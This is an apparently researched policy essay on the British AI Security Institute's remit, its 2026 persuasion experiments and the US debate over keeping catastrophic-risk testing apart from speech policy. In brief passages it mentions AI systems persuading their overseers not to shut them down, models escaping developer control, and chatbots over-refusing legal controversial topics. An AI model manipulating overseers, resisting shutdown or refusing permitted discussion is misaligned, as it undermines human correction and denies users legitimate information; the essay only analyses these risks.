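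Critics thought the narrowing was political. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, argued that Britain and the United States were now studying harms that threaten the state, and that officials did not count discrimination among them. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (AI Now Institute, 2025) objected to the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory on the grounds that advanced AI systems have security weaknesses of their own. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, had warned days before the renaming that the government was risking its reputation for trustworthy AI, just after Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit.

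The critics are right that leaving a harm out of an institute's work is as much a political choice as putting it in. The renaming was a political redirection, but it is much less clear that it was partisan. Dropping work on discrimination had no obvious appeal to Labour voters. A wish to stay on good terms with Washington would better explain the timing, though none of these critics had direct evidence of that motive.

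In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up Kyle's old department, which separated the two fields further. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, while online safety and misinformation moved to the culture department, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. In that document, ministers did not say which department would take on the work on AI bias that Kyle had said his would do.

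### The persuasion experiments

The institute has continued to study how chatbots affect people's opinions and feelings. According to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*, its researchers found that propaganda from a chatbot could be 50% more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI, and that nearly a tenth of British people used chatbots for emotional purposes every week.

In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published the institute's most ambitious work on persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covered four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The institute funded the work, and several of the researchers, including Summerfield, worked there.

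In the first three experiments, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes with either a person or a leading AI system, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

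| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement | Extra effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

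The human expert debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly afterwards, but the improvement could be due to chance.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, they no longer outperformed the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims in a typical AI conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12.

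Across the groups, persuasion correlated closely with the number of claims, and more closely with the total number than with the number of accurate ones. Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system increased the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

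In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the canvassers nor the AI system had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants had also agreed to a long conversation for pay, which few voters would do for a campaign. These results show that AI systems are better persuaders than experts in a text chat, but they are weak evidence that a single chat could swing an election. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but these experiments did not test them.

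### Why persuasion is both a security and a speech question

The security worry is that a fraudster or a hostile government could hold thousands of these conversations at once without hiring anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues add that an AI system with harmful aims might use the same skill on the people who are supposed to check it. The institute's policy forbids sharing most of the transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

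But the conversations were also ordinary arguments about British policy. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap, skilful advocacy could help small charities compete with rich organisations and might leave people better informed. Unlike instructions for making a nerve agent, which are dangerous whoever asks for them, a persuasive message about public policy does harm only if it is deceptive, secretly comes from someone with an interest in misleading people, or serves a bad cause, and voters disagree about which causes are bad.

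A safeguard against AI persuasion could therefore easily become a rule about content. In their experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how many of the persuaders' claims were accurate by having software compare them with information on the web. If a government made companies run the same check on their chatbots' political answers, officials would have to approve a standard of truth for political argument, much as critics accused CISA of doing with social media posts.

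The experiment with shorter, slower messages suggests another approach. Limiting the length or speed of a chatbot's political messages would reduce its advantage without anyone judging which claims were true. But someone would still have to decide which conversations were political, and campaigners could object that limiting length restricts speech.

The persuasion research clearly fitted the institute's 2023 plan, but whether it fits the current remit is a matter of interpretation. The 2025 announcement excluded bias and freedom of speech but did not mention persuasion. On 28 October 2025, twelve days after the experiments began, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute studied the most serious risks, "including" cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, criminal misuse and autonomous systems (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Her list omitted persuasion,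 though she did not present it as complete. Continuing a task from the founding plan is not mission creep. Still, a politician who dislikes the findings could ask why an institute that tells the public it doesn't focus on speech is testing how to change voters' minds on policy.

### Other choices of scope

The first institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, had narrow mandates. Araujo and colleagues explain that regulators in each sector can deal with AI's effects there, but the most advanced models change so fast that they need a dedicated body. On that reasoning, work on bias in hiring belongs with an employment regulator. Persuasion is harder to assign, because a general-purpose chatbot can argue about anything.

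The European Union made a broader choice. Its AI Office regulates AI across the EU market, according to Araujo and colleagues, and also evaluates general-purpose models as a safety institute would. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of such models show that they comply with its AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models who sign the safety part must assess four "systemic" risks:

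- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

The EU's code defines harmful manipulation as using AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups, or of people who make important decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. It puts manipulation on the same list as weapons. The drafters at first included large-scale discrimination too, but later took it off the compulsory list. The code and Britain's institute therefore have a similar scope, which includes manipulation but not bias. However, the EU can fine developers who break the AI Act, and the code asks companies to act on what they find, so the meaning of "harmful" matters more in Brussels than in London, where researchers only publish results.

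Singapore's institute has a wider remit than the first three. In 2024 the government gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre it had funded since 2022. Besides testing models, the institute works on "content assurance", which includes ways to tell where content came from and whether AI made it. The American institute lost similar work on labelling in 2025. In India, Araujo and colleagues found that people debating a possible institute cared about AI in health, education and farming as well as safety. A safety body can deal with synthetic content without becoming partisan, and how that work is received probably depends a good deal on whether the country's parties were already fighting over censorship.

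### An institute without a statute

Ministers created Britain's institute without legislation, and no law defines its purpose. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six arrangements for governing AI on a scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing, and called the British institute's legitimacy "strained". Rost cited the lack of legislation, two changes of mandate in 15 months, and the omission of bias from the mandate, which raised doubts about whose concerns the institute served.

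The argument about authorisation is sound, but the rating is less informative. It is one analyst's judgement, as Rost acknowledges. The two shifts, from broad safety towards national security and then to the new name, look more like one change in two stages. Rost also rated the EU's AI Act as "strained" despite calling it the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world, so a vote in a legislature does not guarantee a better score by this method. Rost asked whether an arrangement gives reasons that the people subject to it could accept, not what the public thinks of it. The paper is therefore relevant to democratic authorisation but offers little evidence about perceived legitimacy.

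The lack of a statute also causes practical problems. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to hold back new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). It had no legal power to insist on access, since companies share their models voluntarily.

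Pressure for legislation grew during 2026. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator with the power to demand access to models (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). At an event in Parliament in September, speakers wanted the AI Security Institute to have a statutory footing (Figueiredo, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, 2026). In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British policy. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), concluded that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government "accountable to Parliament".

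Accountability had caused friction. In a letter to the institute's director, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and waited almost two months for a confirmation.

Ministers were unconvinced that they needed a new law. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to build the most advanced language models in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) said this was overstated, because a developer who copies material without permission usually risks a lawsuit rather than a ban. Breese also describes legislators as torn between preventing a future catastrophe and addressing harms AI already causes, such as effects on mental health.

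That disagreement matters for what a statute would say. A power to demand access to models would solve the problem of September 2026, but it would not settle whether the institute should study bias, persuasion or neither. If Parliament granted the power but left the institute's purpose as vague as it is now, ministers could assign new subjects to a stronger institute as easily as Kyle removed old ones. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help build a British industry of firms that test AI systems. They accept that this would take "a conscious political decision" to widen its mandate, a decision that a minister could currently make in a press release.

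## Whether joining catastrophic-risk work to speech policy would cost cross-party trust

If a government gave an AI safety institute work on speech and content policy, the institute would both test AI systems for catastrophic risk and judge or advise on what those systems may say. Even a small misinformation team would count as a merger of the two jobs.

### The argument for keeping them apart

People who oppose a merger reason roughly as follows:

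1. Supporters of both parties want the government to protect them from AI catastrophes.
2. Speech and content policy divides them.
3. If one institute does both jobs, people who distrust its work on speech will come to distrust its work on catastrophic risk.
4. When the party that distrusts the institute takes power, the institute will lose its access to AI models, its money or its existence.

Soon after the 2024 election, Dean Ball, an American policy writer, made this case in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He blamed what he called "everything is everything" politics, in which an administration uses each policy to advance all its other causes. His main example was NIST's guidance on AI risk, which advised companies to consult environmental groups, among many others, and to weigh equity and the planet before they used AI. The guidance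 was voluntary, but legislators in several states wrote it into AI bills as a standard for compliance. Ball thought this had turned so many Republicans against "AI safety" that some wanted to close the institute.

A few months later, in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, Ball argued for keeping the institute and raising its budget. He considered it obvious that a government should know whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. He also hoped the institute would help develop tests of how well AI does ordinary jobs, such as updating hospital records, so that buyers and regulators could tell good performance from bad. So the argument for separation is compatible with a much wider mandate, provided that the new subjects don't divide the parties.

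The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, responded to the renaming of Britain's institute in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It agreed that "AI safety" had stretched to cover emotional harm, which it called a highly partisan issue, but worried that Britain had cut too much. The new remit concentrated on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and seemed to leave out AI systems that fail by themselves while running a power grid or a water supply. The group compared this to checking an aircraft's pilot and ignoring the aircraft. British ministers later listed autonomous systems among the institute's subjects, so the fear was at least partly mistaken. The warning still matters for anyone drafting a narrower mandate, because malfunction is a technical subject on which the parties have no obvious disagreement.

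### How the argument fares against the evidence

The claim that both parties want protection is the best supported of the four. Majorities of both parties told pollsters in 2026 that they wanted more regulation of AI. In July 2026 a Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act on catastrophic risk with five original cosponsors, including the Republican Scott Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Ball, who is sceptical of most AI regulation, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that AI-aided bioweapons are "a real threat model, obviously". But Republican support for regulation weakens when a poll question mentions falling behind China. Support from both parties is probably more secure for an institute that tests models than for one with the power to delay them.

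Only some speech policy divides the parties. They disagree about false claims and offensive opinions, but they agree about child abuse images, and in 2025 they mostly agreed about Chinese propaganda. Both parties also want some content policy. A summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, a Republican, describes a bill that would write Trump's order against "woke AI" into law and have NIST set standards for watermarking and detecting AI-made content. The institute would therefore probably lose Republican trust if its catastrophic-risk work were joined to speech policy under a Democratic president, and Democratic trust if this happened under a Republican president and was aimed at "ideological bias".

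The argument depends most on suspicion spreading from one task to the other. In experiments, an institution that took a political side lost trust in its unrelated work too, whereas a central bank that only took on a new subject did not. In AI policy, Hageman quotes a House report which complained that AI companies had "raced to comply with the government's directives", even letting officials inspect models before release. Those inspections were the institute's safety tests. Its writers distrusted the Biden administration on speech and treated the tests as part of the same scheme. This shows suspicion spreading from speech policy to safety testing among politicians, but no pollster has asked whether the same happened among voters.

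The same example makes separation look less effective as a remedy. People distrusted the institute largely because of what other parts of the government had done, including Biden's order, NIST's guidance and research grants for moderation tools. Ball wrote that many people in Washington thought the institute was helping to make AI "woke", although he knew of nothing it had published that fitted the description. He did not mention its consortium agreement, which did encourage work on bias. But if he was broadly right, an institute can get a partisan reputation from the work of other offices. Moving speech work to another office would then help only partly, and it would help less if the government kept calling both kinds of work "AI safety".

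The prediction that a distrusted institute will be crippled has the weakest support. The American institute did some work on fairness and labelling in 2024, and it survived the change of government with a new name and mission statement, as MeriTalk notes. It came closest to being crippled for a reason that had little to do with speech. On the first day of Trump's second term, the federal personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing recent hires, who are easier to fire, and nearly everyone at the institute was a recent hire. The institute's director was dismissed and its published reports stopped in 2026, after it had already given up fairness and labelling. CISA fits the prediction better, although its cuts had other causes too.

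A merger would probably do harm, but how much is uncertain. If another body can do the content work equally well, even a modest risk to catastrophic-risk testing is a good reason to keep the jobs apart. If nobody else will do it, keeping them apart means the content work doesn't get done, and the choice is much harder.

### The case for doing both

Neglecting a harm also loses trust, and the people who suffer it are the most likely to withdraw theirs. At NIST's November 2023 workshop to plan the institute, Oduro asked that every working group address bias, since it affects how evaluators test models and handle synthetic content. NIST did not take this up, and it turned a proposed group on society and technology into one on safety and security. The institute was therefore already moving away from social harms under Biden. Someone who lost a job or a loan because of a faulty AI system has little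 reason to trust an institute that studies only disasters that have not happened yet. American bank regulators lost standing before 2008 through similar neglect.

This objection matters for cross-party trust in particular, because either party could have the lower trust share. If the people who care most about discrimination are mostly Democrats, leaving it out may lower Democratic trust just as including it may lower Republican trust. No one has measured either effect, so it would be a mistake to assume that the narrow mandate is neutral.

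A narrow mandate also doesn't protect an institute from the government of the day. CAISSI's staff were reportedly answering to a White House office in late 2026, when the institute's mandate was narrower than at its founding. A government can also affect speech with powers unrelated to speech. In June 2026, the Trump administration put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a public explanation, and the company blocked them for all users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that such controls can do far more damage to free expression than pressure over particular answers. A rule that kept an AI safety institute out of content policy would not have prevented these controls.

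Some harms from speech could also become catastrophic, for example if AI systems persuaded their supervisors not to shut them down or helped a hostile government destabilise a country. The record so far is less alarming. According to FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, studies from Princeton, the EU and Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, affected the 2024 election results in places such as the United States, Europe and India. But AI systems were much less persuasive in 2024 than in 2026, so this finding is only limited reassurance.

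The objection about neglect is the hardest of these to answer, but it is a reason for someone in government to work on bias, not necessarily the institute. The possibility of catastrophic persuasion is a reason for an institute to study persuasion. Neither reason requires the institute to decide which opinions an AI system may express, which is the part of content policy most likely to divide the parties.

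### Four boundary cases

A more useful way to draw the boundary is to ask whether the people who run a test need an answer key that the parties dispute. "Speech" is too broad a category because it covers almost everything a chatbot does.

An institute does not need a speech policy to test whether a model refuses to give instructions for a biological weapon. Specialists can judge whether the instructions would work and whether they go beyond what anyone could find in a library. Hardly any voters think a chatbot should provide them. But safeguards can spread to related subjects on which people disagree. In 2024 the think tank The Future of Free Speech gave six major chatbots 268 prompts on controversial but legal topics, including the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory. The chatbots refused more than 40% of them, and about 25% when the think tank repeated the test a year later. Refusing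 to discuss where a virus came from does not make a model safer. An institute should therefore score whether a model gives practical help with making a weapon, not whether it discusses the subject.

Some work on AI persuasion in elections doesn't require judging political views. Researchers can measure how far a chatbot moves opinion without deciding which opinion is right, especially if they assign it to argue for each side equally often. Investigators can also look into whether a foreign government runs a network of accounts without judging the views those accounts express. Officials start choosing between viewpoints when they decide which of the chatbot's claims are misleading, or which political messages a company should block. Public support for a rule doesn't spare them that choice. In a Future of Free Speech survey of 33 countries, no more than 38% of respondents in any country approved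 of deepfakes of politicians. But even if a ban were popular with both parties, someone would still have to decide whether a fake video of a minister is fraud or satire. An institute could publish measurements of persuasion and leave rules about campaigning to an election authority or the legislature.

Synthetic sexual images of children are clearly content, but, like other abuse material, they rarely call for a political judgement. Britain's institute covers them although its remit leaves out freedom of speech. A Texas legislator who wants light regulation of AI is quoted in Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* as saying that guardrails were needed "in particular when it has to do with protecting children". But a mandate to protect children is much broader than a mandate to prevent abuse images, which are a crime. It could cover a chatbot's romantic conversations, as in Australia,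 and eventually its answers to a teenager's questions about gender. It is also doubtful that work on abuse images belongs with catastrophic risk, since police forces and child protection bodies know the subject better.

Scoring a model's answers for political slant requires a disputed answer key. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* recounts how Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened in July 2025 to investigate OpenAI after its chatbot ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the answer objectively wrong, citing evidence such as the American embassy's move to Jerusalem. Someone else could cite different facts and reach the opposite ranking. Bailey had earlier represented Missouri in *Murthy v. Missouri*, where the state accused federal officials of the same kind of pressure.

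Testers can reduce the problem with mirrored requests, such as asking for a poem praising each party's candidate and checking whether the model refuses only one. This catches crude favouritism, but someone still has to decide which requests count as mirror images, and a fair model need not treat a true claim and a false one alike. Even people who favour keeping safety work separate from speech policy can miss how easily political testing returns. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball helped draft the White House AI plan. That plan led to the centre's political scoring of DeepSeek.

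The answers to these questions can change over time. Few people in 2019 would have expected the origin of a virus or the safety of a vaccine to become a partisan issue. An institute would have to review its tests regularly, including those that seemed uncontroversial when it wrote them.

### Safeguards compared

Legislators and advocates have proposed several ways to keep an institute out of partisan disputes, or to expose it if it enters them. Earlier attempts of each kind have had very different results.

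| Safeguard | Nearest precedent | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion written into statute | 2009 law barring the FDA from banning cigarettes outright | Still in force |
| Separate body for content | Disinformation Governance Board, 2022 | Abolished within four months |
| Published tests | American institute's reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Government reportedly told the centre to stop such reports in June 2026 |
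| Disclosure of officials' contacts with companies | 2024 bill for reports by inspectors general | Never became law |
| Governance shared between parties | Federal Trade Commission, with seats for both parties | Trump dismissed both Democratic members in March 2025 |

The most developed attempt to define the subject by law is a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in one of three ways:

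- by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that is not publicly available;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

A model that spread false claims about an election would not meet this definition, however many people believed them. A model that tricked people out of more than $1 billion without supervision would meet it, because the draft counts theft by false pretences. The draft sensibly separates deception used to steal from deception used to persuade.

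But the definition limits only what developers must manage, not what the centre may study. Obernolte and Trahan give the centre 27 duties, which range from evaluating foreign AI systems to listing priority occupations for job training. One is to develop methods for detecting and labelling synthetic content. Another is to research the "risks" of advanced AI, which could include bias or misinformation. Putting an institute into law therefore doesn't narrow its work unless the law also says what it may not do. The Cato Institute wants the bill to require content-neutral standards that suppress nothing beyond a list of catastrophic harms.

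Banning a safety institution from any work concerning speech would stop tests for weapons instructions, while banning it only from judging outputs by their viewpoint would not. *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (Office of Rep. Hageman, 2026) describes a bill similar to the narrower ban. Citizens could sue federal employees who press, or merely encourage, an AI company to alter its models' answers because of viewpoint, ideology or religious belief. Read literally, the bill could also expose an official who pressed a contractor to remove a progressive slant, although Hageman's office presents it as serving the same aim as Trump's order on "woke AI". A rule that restrains both parties would be a better basis for cross-party trust than a rule that restrains only one of them.

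The legal protection might also be short-lived. The section of the draft that establishes the centre would expire three years after becoming law unless Congress renewed it. This makes the centre more accountable, but a hostile majority could close it by doing nothing.

A separate body for content would spare the institute from ruling on political speech. It would do less to protect the content work, which is contested and would no longer be attached to a more popular task. The Disinformation Governance Board was set up without a legislative vote and did not last. Australia's online safety regulator, which has survived, was backed by several votes. A government that separates the two jobs and wants both to survive would need to legislate for the content body as well. Britain has not legislated for its work on bias.

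Publishing tests lets people who distrust the government check what its staff did, which matters more as AI companies and officials work more closely together. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the American centre had stopped publishing, according to ABC News. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would only partly solve this. The centre would publish summaries of audit findings across companies, but it would need a company's consent to release information the company had given it for an evaluation. An institute could keep dangerous details secret and still publish its questions, its scoring rules and a summary for each model. If these included a score for political narratives, readers of either party could see how staff had decided what was misleading. Publication may do more to prevent a loss of trust than to win trust back, since the experiments found that announcing measures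 to protect neutrality did not make people more trusting.

Disclosure requirements target "jawboning", informal official pressure to change what private companies publish. FIRE's *Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency (SMART) Act* (2024), a model bill, would require federal employees and contractors to report their communications with platforms about content. Each report would include the message's purpose, the statutory authority for sending it, and any formal or informal working relationship with the company. FIRE has since proposed applying the same rule to chatbots.

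The requirement to name a statute is the most useful part for controlling mission creep. An official reinterpreting a mandate would have to do so in writing, at the time, where Congress could object. CISA's staff would have had to state which infrastructure law covered a post about voting. Disclosure would also help people who sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, a public record might have supplied the missing evidence on whether officials' messages influenced the platforms' decisions.

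FIRE's proposed disclosure rule exempts the president and vice president, whom companies have the most reason to fear, and a federal law would not have covered Bailey, a state official. The rule would also be hard to apply to an AI safety institute, whose staff routinely talk to companies about what their models refuse. Disclosing every message immediately could reveal a weakness before the company had fixed it, so the rule would need to allow delays or summaries for security matters.

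Disclosure has supporters in both parties, including Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden, who sponsored the Senate bill against jawboning. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Toward a Jawboning Transparency Act* says that people who agree on the problem rarely agree on the solution. A narrower bill, the *Transparency in Bureaucratic Communications Act* (2024), would have required inspectors general to report on agencies' contacts with digital services, but it lapsed. Obernolte and Trahan propose only a study of official pressure on AI platforms. The commerce secretary would run it, although the centre that talks to AI companies most often is in the same department.

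Governance shared between the parties has the least support in practice. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told ABC News that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in charge of AI policy, but neither the British nor the American institute has a board with seats for both parties. Under the Obernolte and Trahan draft, the commerce secretary would choose the director alone. Reserving seats by law would not guarantee that both parties keep them. Congress had allowed presidents to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, but Trump dismissed the two Democrats anyway.

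A milder version would use congressional committees, where both parties already sit. The draft would have the director report every year to one committee in each chamber on the centre's budget, goals and measures of success. Minority members could then ask about a new task before it grew large. They would have little power to stop it, but they could tell their voters whether the centre was still doing the job both parties had approved.
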